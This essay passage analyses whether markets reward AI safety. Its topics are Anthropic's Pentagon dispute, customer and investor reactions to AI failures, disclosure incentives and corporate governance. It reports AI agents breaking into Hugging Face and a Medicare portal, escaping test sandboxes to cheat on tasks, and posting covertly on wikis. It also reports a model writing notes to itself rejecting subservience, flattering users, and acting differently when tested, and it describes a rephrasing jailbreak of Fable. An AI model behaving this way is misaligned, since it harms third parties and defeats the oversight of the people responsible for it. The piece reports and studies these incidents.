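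On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or possibly force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

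Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system (Fortune, 2026). The government had never applied the label to an American company. Anthropic received formal notice of the label on 4 March, and two days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

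OpenAI soon took over some of the work. It announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Altman later said he was working with the Pentagon to add more guardrails around surveillance. PPC Land reported that the State Department switched its chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model.

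### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, in San Francisco and in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the law on supply-chain risks.

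Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked. But she didn't believe officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban and were still discussing work with its Mythos model. The government's lawyers also pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

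On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a two-to-one ruling under a 2018 procurement security law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

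Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

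### What Anthropic lost

In March, Anthropic's executives gave the courts estimates of the damage, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, listed them. Some of the estimates overlap, so adding them up would count some losses twice.

| Business at risk | Executives' estimate, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue |
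| All public-sector customers | More than $500 million in expected annual recurring revenue could shrink or disappear |
| Food and Drug Administration project | More than $100 million in expected revenue lost when a partner chose another model |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million disrupted |
| One contract | $15 million paused |
| One financial technology customer | Contract cut from $10 million to $5 million |
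| The whole company | 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars" |

More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. A pharmaceutical company asked to shorten its contract by ten months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

Customers outside government had good reason to worry. For example, a manufacturer might save $1 million a year by using Claude and earn $50 million a year in profit from Pentagon contracts. It should drop Claude if it sees more than a 2% chance of losing those contracts by keeping it. Hegseth's announcement seemed to put the chance far above 2%.

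On 5 March, Amodei (2026) tried to reassure customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers also concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Customers were left wondering for 25 days whether Hegseth's post had legal effect, until 24 March, when, according to S&P Global, a government lawyer conceded in court that it had none.

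The largest estimate of the damage now looks too pessimistic, though nobody can prove it. Based on its published growth rates, Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third. The $150 million in Pentagon business was less than 1% of a year's revenue even at the first-quarter rate. Executives also had a reason to stress the damage because they were asking a judge for urgent help.

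Revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. But Anthropic was short of computing power for part of the year, so other customers may have used some of the capacity that the customers it lost would have needed. In its prospectus, the company still said only that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, Nolan reported.

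### What Anthropic gained

Many consumers took Anthropic's side. On the weekend after the ban, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day compared with the day before. Bloomberg described "unprecedented demand" for Claude.

These numbers are less valuable than they look. The App Store ranks apps by recent downloads, so first place doesn't show how many people stayed or paid. Someone who deletes the ChatGPT app can still use the website, and OpenAI may save money in the short run when it loses a user who never paid.

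To replace $150 million a year in Pentagon revenue, Anthropic would need 625,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year. If 5% of new users subscribed, it would need 12.5 million new users, or 50 million if the typical subscriber left after three months.

There is little public evidence on how long the consumer gains lasted. Anthropic's share of business customers in Ramp's data kept growing until at least October, but better coding models are a more likely explanation than one weekend's news.

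The dispute probably improved Anthropic's standing with researchers. Dozens of scientists at OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, signed a letter to the court supporting the company. They agreed that current AI can't safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. Anthropic might like to hire some of these people, though signing the letter doesn't mean they want to change jobs.

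It is debatable how much of the damage was a cost of safety. If Lin is right, the two restrictions alone could have cost Anthropic only its Pentagon business, and the wider losses came from the government's anger at public criticism. But if Anthropic had quietly given up the Pentagon contract, few consumers would have heard about the restrictions and switched to Claude because of them.

### Why the government cut off Fable and Mythos

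The government interfered with Anthropic's sales again on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, but its older models stayed available.

A weakness in Fable's safeguards reportedly led to the export restrictions. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House, and the restrictions followed, according to press reports summarised in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Some reports said Amazon had told Anthropic first. Some analysts doubted Amazon's motives because it also sells rival models.

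Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, said the usual response to such a flaw is to report it to the company and let the company fix it.

None of this shows that the government was punishing Anthropic for its safety stance. Officials said they were concerned that Fable was not safe enough, and they lifted the restrictions within three weeks. But the two sides were already in court, and Hegseth celebrated by posting that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to throw Anthropic out. The feud may have made officials less willing to settle the matter quietly. Anthropic's own warnings may also have influenced them. In April the company had called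 Mythos's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release, so officials had reason to take a report of a leak seriously.

Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The 19-day suspension may have cost Anthropic about as much as a year without the Pentagon's business. Anthropic took in roughly $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the two models would have brought in 10% of that, and half of the affected customers used older Claude models instead, the suspension cost about $120 million in sales.

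### Whether the brand is only marketing

Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had argued in October 2025 that the company was spreading fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups and protect its own position. Amodei replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that the California safety law the company had supported exempted smaller developers. Amodei has told Fortune that AI safety "continues to be the highest-level focus".

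Both sides can cite Anthropic's conduct in February 2026. The company gave up Pentagon revenue to keep two restrictions, but it also dropped its pledge to pause development. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence of sincerity than a written policy, because a company that cared only about sales would probably have accepted them. Hegseth had spelled out the penalty beforehand, and Anthropic could hardly have counted on consumers to make up for the loss.

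However, the refusal is evidence only about those two uses. A bank that admires Anthropic for refusing has learned almost nothing about whether the company protects customers' records or how well it tests its models for biological weapons abilities. If the bank pays more because of the dispute, it is paying for safeguards it hasn't checked.

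## Whether customers leave after safety failures

A developer has a reason to be careful even when a bank trusts it without checking its safeguards, as long as the bank would leave after a failure. Klein and Leffler's theory assumes that every customer would leave. AI companies had several well-publicised failures in the second half of 2026, and payment records show roughly how American businesses reacted.

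### The failures and the figures

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluator METR (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026). Businesses were already using one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol.

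Another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The public learned of it later that month.

OpenAI also began publishing a list of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. By 16 October the list had 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

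eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* reported that agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's business systems in October through another company's software. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not their conversations or its model weights.

The table shows the share of US businesses in Ramp's data that paid each developer. The June and September figures come from the monthly changes that Ramp published, so they may be off by about a tenth of a percentage point.

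| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 39.5% | 41.0% | |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | Hugging Face break-in |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% | Investigators' reports on the break-in |
| September | 40.6% | 43.7% | Medicare breach and OpenAI's first published cases |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | More OpenAI cases; intrusion at Anthropic |

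OpenAI's share of businesses in the sample rose by 0.09 percentage points in August, the first full month after the break-in, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. That is a net gain of about nine customers per 10,000 businesses. OpenAI's best month was September, when most of the other bad news came out. Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points in the month of its own intrusion.

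Spending data show no obvious customer backlash either. Kharazian reports that businesses' spending on tokens grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October. Ramp's separate data from companies that track their token use showed Anthropic gaining share that month, which is evidence against reading its slower spending growth as a reaction to the intrusion. Ramp covers only American businesses, so we can't tell from its data whether OpenAI lost customers in Australia.

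### What else changed in August

*OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported on 24 August that OpenAI had been growing faster than Anthropic so far that quarter. In the complete August figures, Anthropic's share rose by more than OpenAI's, but OpenAI clearly didn't shrink.

Much else happened that summer besides the break-in. Willison notes that Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement. The new model may have attracted some of OpenAI's customers. Both companies then cut their prices. By the time Ramp published its August figures, the average price of a million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak, to $0.68.

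Kitson's article cites Ramp's economist, Kharazian, who thought that developers liked OpenAI's latest products and that Anthropic's Fable model had struggled because of its price and data retention rule. If that is right, Anthropic may have lost more business that summer because of the retention rule, which was a safety measure, than OpenAI lost because of a safety failure.

Changes in total AI spending also complicate the comparison. Among the 1% of businesses that spend the most on AI, median spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205. Ramp attributed the drop to summer holidays, lower prices and a shift to cheaper models, and didn't mention the break-in.

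To measure the effect of the break-in, we would need to know how many customers OpenAI would have had without it. If its share would otherwise have risen by half a point in August, then the break-in lowered it by about 0.4 points, a loss of 1% of its customers. The published figures can't rule this out, but they make a mass departure very unlikely. If one in ten customers had left, OpenAI's share would have dropped to about 36% unless it had replaced nearly all of them within weeks.

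A slower reaction is still possible. Companies with annual contracts can't leave until those contracts expire, and Ramp counts a company as a customer even if it has moved most of its work elsewhere.

The break-in probably hurt OpenAI more through delays than through lost customers. OpenAI tightened its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". It also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold while it built new safeguards, according to a report quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI made these decisions itself, and nothing suggests that customers demanded them.

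### Why customers had little reason to leave

The agents harmed people who weren't OpenAI's customers. A company that used GPT-5.6 Sol to write software had the same product after the break-in as before. OpenAI had also switched off some of the model's usual safeguards for the test, so customers could reasonably think the version they used was less dangerous. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that even Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", described its direct effects as "minor".

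Customers also had no obviously safer company to turn to. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had described similar incidents, in which agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens across all the major AI companies. Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September.

Suppose a customer thinks that any vendor's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing it $100,000 of damage. After the break-in, it raises its estimate to 3% for OpenAI, but also to 2.5% for OpenAI's rivals, because they build agents in much the same way. Switching to a rival would reduce its expected loss by only $500 a year, whereas changing vendors cost the insurer in the earlier example $32,000. A better model that saves one employee an hour a week, at $50 an hour, is worth about $2,600 a year, or about five times as much as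 the extra safety.

Many companies already pay more than one AI vendor. In October, 56.8% of businesses in Ramp's data paid for some kind of AI, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 44.8% paid Anthropic. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is at least 70% of OpenAI's customers in the data. These companies can move their most sensitive work to Claude within days and keep their OpenAI subscriptions. OpenAI then loses some revenue, but less than it would if they had to choose one vendor.

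Companies didn't seem especially wary of OpenAI's agents, even though agents had caused the trouble. In the August survey that Marshall reported, 69% of the 75 companies using OpenAI's tools for building agents had made them their main platform, compared with 38% of the 45 companies using Anthropic's equivalent. Many of OpenAI's customers had probably made that choice before July, so the survey is stronger evidence that they stayed with OpenAI than that they approved of its agents.

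### When users prefer the less safe model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it far too flattering. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged people who described stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. The update also gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which can reward flattery.

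Users then complained loudly about the flattering version, so not all of them preferred it. But the complaints don't seem to have slowed ChatGPT's growth, from about 500 million weekly users that spring to 700 million by August.

An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence about preferences. People discussed personal conflicts with AI models, and those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer that trained its models only to bring users back would therefore tend to make them more flattering.

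Users protested for a different reason in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter users less. Many people missed the older model's warmth, and some described losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. When it removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, people protested again, although several families suing OpenAI blamed GPT-4o for a relative's death.

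Before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be roughly 800,000 of its approximately 800 million weekly users. If a tenth of them cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose about $19 million a year, which it could easily afford. The 0.1% figure understates the model's popularity, because people using the free version couldn't choose it.

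Both episodes show that customers can push a developer away from safety as well as towards it. Grok's growth during its image scandal is another example, though that growth was short-lived. The GPT-4o protesters may have valued the model's tone and familiarity more than its flattery, however, and a developer can make a model warm without making it agree with everything.

### Whether it pays to report a failure

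OpenAI's customers don't seem to have punished it for disclosing its agents' misbehaviour, since its share rose in September. Governments and courts have been less forgiving. California cited OpenAI's disclosures in its lawsuit, and Australia responded to the Medicare breach with plans for a new regulator.

A developer that finds a problem can compare the cost of reporting it with the risk of hiding it. Let K be the cost of the bad publicity, lawsuits and regulation that follow when the problem becomes public. Let d be the probability that outsiders discover it anyway, and M the extra penalty for having hidden it. Reporting costs K and hiding costs d(K + M) on average, so reporting is cheaper only if

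M > K(1 − d)/d.

If K is $10 million, the penalty for hiding the problem must be more than $10 million when outsiders have a 50% chance of finding it, and more than $90 million when they have a 10% chance.

OpenAI's agents had also posted about 18,000 messages on a dormant German wiki. Outside researchers published the evidence in September, before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's explanation was that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

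Investigators later found that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites in this way, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Discovery is therefore fairly likely when agents leave traces on the public internet.

The chance that outsiders will discover a problem is close to zero for many problems that arise during training. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an unreleased version of Astra that left notes telling itself to feel "no obligation to be subservient" to users. This happened 27 times, and outsiders would probably never have known if OpenAI hadn't told them. Disclosing the incidents is some evidence of good faith, because OpenAI's reporting framework is voluntary and lets the company leave cases out.

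Economists have argued that sellers will disclose even without a legal duty, because buyers assume the worst about a seller that stays silent. This argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has something to disclose. A developer that publishes nothing may be hiding its failures, may not have looked for them, or may have had none. Suppose two developers each have 100 serious incidents in a year. The first searches thoroughly and publishes the 80 it finds, while the second finds and publishes only 10. A buyer who only counts published incidents will choose the second developer, even though it knows less about its own models.

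Some companies evidently expect to be penalized for safety failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two incidents that companies would share only anonymously, and METR can't rule out much worse ones that nobody reported. Wijk and colleagues, METR's investigators, acknowledge that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

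Developers can also gain from disclosing problems with their models. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of OpenAI, wrote that the company had "done a good thing" by describing such problems in detail. Praise like this may help with recruiting and regulators but is unlikely to win many sales.

Mandatory reporting would reduce the disadvantage of being honest, because every developer would have to disclose the same kinds of failure. But existing rules leave large gaps. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover OpenAI's incidents. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report other serious harm, but these reports go to regulators rather than the public. The German wiki incident doesn't clearly fit either category.

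Australia plans to require companies to report AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly, which would raise M. A government can also lower K for companies that report their own incidents. America's FAA has done this for pilots since the 1970s by waiving penalties for most who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential NASA programme.

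## How investors and shareholders treat safety commitments

A developer that keeps its customers after a failure could still lose its investors' confidence. Investors can reward a careful company with cheaper capital, or use votes and private pressure to change how a careless company behaves. They can also punish caution, because a company that delays releasing its models may grow more slowly.

### Risk and growth in a share price

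A standard formula for the value of a company's shares is

V = D/(r − g),

where D is the cash it can pay shareholders next year, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is how fast the payments grow. Suppose a developer can pay out $30 billion next year, investors require 10% and the payments grow by 6% a year. The shares are worth $750 billion. If better safeguards persuade investors to accept 9.9%, the value rises by about $19 billion. But if the safeguards also slow growth to 5.9%, the whole gain disappears. A single month's delay does far less harm, because it costs sales once and needn't affect long-run growth.

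Lenders can also reward safety by charging lower interest rates. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes financing from Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion, a rate 0.1 percentage points lower would save it $42 million a year.

Funds that own the whole market have an extra reason to care about catastrophes. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, including one AI developer, and a disaster would wipe out half of the other companies' $70 trillion value. A precaution lowers the developer's value by $15 billion but cuts the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The fund loses $750 million on the developer and gains an average of $1.75 billion on the other companies, while an investor who owns only the developer's shares just loses money.

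### What investors paid for Anthropic

Anthropic planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). It priced them at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). A private funding round in May had valued it at $965 billion. The public offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

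Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading, even though US stock indexes hit seven-month lows that day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell to $88.91 the next day (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

Anthropic's safety commitments did not deter investors, but they may have lowered the price, and the sale would have looked just as successful either way. If investors would have paid $90 for the same business with ordinary governance, Anthropic's unusual structure reduced the company's value by about $125 billion.

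In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to the public might lead some investors to value it less. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the filing and thought the filing's details could lower the score to 5.5 but raise it only to 8.5. There is also evidence of a discount at other companies. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) found that US companies with two classes of shares tended to be worth less the more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their claim on profits.

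On the day of the listing, however, the investment bank Needham recommended buying the shares and set a price target of $150 (Dina, 2026, in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Needham doesn't seem to have discounted the shares much for governance concerns, though analysts are often optimistic about new listings.

Investors seemed to care much more about growth than about safety commitments. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) collected their reactions to the filing. Optimists liked the revenue per employee and the number of large customers, while pessimists worried about the computing bills and customers who can leave at any time. When Anthropic's third-quarter growth turned out slower, its value in prediction markets fell by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz.

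### What shareholders can't do

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation is the first of three arrangements that let it put safety ahead of its shareholders' financial interests. In *Berkeley Law professor*, Gadinis (2026) cites a Delaware ruling from July that directors of ordinary corporations must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, while directors of public benefit corporations must also weigh other people's interests. Gadinis told AP that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty if they had rejected Elon Musk's very high offer because they distrusted him. A public benefit corporation could refuse such an offer.

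The second is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors. The third is a special share, owned by the seven founders' company, that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and elects the other three directors.

| Arrangement | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Directors can give up profit for safety | They can also choose profit, and only shareholders can sue |
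| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Most directors can support a delay without fearing that investors will vote them out | The trust doesn't manage the company |
| Founders' share | The founders can defeat any proposal from other shareholders | They can use it for growth as easily as for safety |

Selling more ordinary shares doesn't dilute the founders' voting majority, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), though if the founders can't agree, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. A proposal for stricter testing that the founders opposed would get only 49.9% of the vote, even if every other shareholder supported it.

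The trust has no such majority. Its members hold no shares in the company, according to Anthropic (2026), so they don't gain when the price rises. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and employees have a lot of money at stake in the share price. He thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. It has also been slow to use its power. In early October one of its four board seats was vacant, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* on the forum LessWrong. Its three directors could only tie with the other three, and Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote.

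The trust also doesn't usually decide whether to release a model. Sharma explains that the chief executive and another executive make the final decision on whether risk assessments and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must approve only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risk other developers already create.

Shareholders who think Anthropic is neglecting its mission have limited options. Under Delaware law, they can sue over how directors balance profit against the mission if they own $2 million of shares, about 24,000 at the offer price. But courts will usually accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. Enforcing the trust agreement is much harder, because outside investors must hold 10% of the relevant voting shares for at least a year, which would cost around $100 billion.

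Investors can still apply pressure through contracts. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, as Zinner reports, and neither has a general vote. But Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so a long delay could cost Anthropic money.

A 90-day delay might well hurt Anthropic's share price, but it wouldn't bankrupt the company. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale of shares, on top of the more than $130 billion it had in June. About $71 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027.

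### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept

OpenAI's history shows that formal control of a company can give a board little power in practice. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a later review found the firing was caused by a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety.

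OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and kept the power to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under the terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

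These powers are formally stronger than those of Anthropic's trust, which elects a majority of the board but can't halt a release itself. But OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate first decides whether a model is safe enough, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Some directors are more independent of the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who coined "alignment tax", joined that board in September 2026 and can observe the company's meetings but not vote.

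Investors might still bring about changes to the safety terms in OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a reasonable price, it wouldn't be surprising if the company asked them to modify the agreement. In that case, investors would have made safety more expensive for OpenAI.

### The 69,800 words of warnings

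Risks take up 69,800 words of Anthropic's prospectus, about 30% of its length. They include catastrophic harm, rogue agents, job losses and the concentration of power in the industry. Anthropic also warns that models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that it doesn't monitor every deployment, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. It also lists political backlash against its views, the cost of delays and gaps in insurance.

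Gadinis considers Anthropic unusually candid. The founders' letter says that the company held back its most capable model until it had built safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". But Gadinis thinks the company should do more to monitor and report its own failures.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company, whereas others find the warnings alarmist. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that harms to other people appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions that workers may lose skills by depending on it. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document about the public's risks.

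The warnings don't oblige Anthropic to do anything, so it could publish all 69,800 words and cut its safety budget the next day. They also help protect it from lawsuits, and a careless company could easily copy them, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic is careful.

Statements about what Anthropic actually does are more binding. If it falsely told investors that it analysed every model for hacking abilities before release, people who bought the shares could sue without proving that it meant to deceive them. The lawsuit would cover only their losses on the shares, so an outsider whom the model harmed would get nothing from it.

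Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report on their progress. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five goals, the first being to solve the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic chose the goals and assesses itself against them. Experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the company has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps, expects the real test to come when that benefit is expensive.

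### Votes on AI at other companies

Shareholders of all four large technology companies in the table voted on AI proposals in 2024. The proposals were advisory, so even a majority wouldn't have forced the companies to act.

If insiders all vote against a proposal, support among other shareholders equals total support divided by the share of votes insiders don't hold. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes, 17% support overall means about 44% support among other shareholders (0.17/0.39).

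| Company | What the proposal asked for | Total support | Votes insiders controlled | Support without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | A report on AI misinformation | About 18% | About 51% | About 37% |
| Meta | A report on AI misinformation | About 17% | About 61% | About 44% |
| Amazon | A board committee on AI | About 10% | About 10% | About 11% |
| Microsoft | A report on how it obtains training data | About 36% | Under 2% | About 36% |

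The adjusted figures would be higher if some outside shareholders didn't vote. The figures show substantial concern among shareholders at Alphabet and Meta, but that concern was about misinformation. None of these proposals called for a company to delay a model or give up revenue, and shareholders might have been much less willing to support one that did.

Some large investors have published what they expect of companies that use AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest shareholders, wants boards to understand and oversee their companies' use of AI, manage its risks and be open about it. Legal & General, a British asset manager, asks for similar things. Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote, has said since 2025 that it may recommend voting against directors, but only if poor oversight of AI has already caused shareholders material harm.

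The biggest index fund managers rarely support such proposals. In the 2024 season, Vanguard backed none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals its US funds voted on, and BlackRock backed about 4%. These managers hold shares in nearly every listed company and should, by the earlier calculation, gain most from preventing a catastrophe. In November 2025, US securities regulators stopped ruling on most requests from companies to leave proposals off the ballot, which made proposals easier to exclude.

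### Share prices after AI failures

Alphabet's shares fell after two well-known AI mistakes. They lost more than 7% in a day in February 2023, when an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a factual error about a telescope. They lost more than 4% in a day in February 2024, after its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Both mistakes were failures of reliability, but investors may have worried more about Google falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI than about the errors themselves. Two falls at one company are also too few to estimate an average effect, which the studies of airline crashes could do.

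Even a good event study would be unlikely to detect the cost of most safety failures. If a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and its share price typically moves 3% a day for unrelated reasons, a single failure would have to change its value by about 6%, or $90 billion, to stand out. The largest fine a company of Anthropic's size could face under the EU's rules for general-purpose models is about $2 billion, or 0.13% of that value. Researchers would need about 2,000 similar events to distinguish an average fall of that size from chance.

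## Why the safety that sells differs from protection against catastrophe

Fines, lawsuits and falling share prices can cost a company no more than it is worth, but a catastrophe could do far more damage than that to other people. Many people therefore expect markets to supply the safety that customers want but too little protection against catastrophe.

### The argument, premise by premise

In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a terrorist used a model to make a contagious pathogen, most victims would have no contract with the developer. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Some victims would be customers, but a customer who switched to a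 safer developer would barely reduce their own chance of infection.

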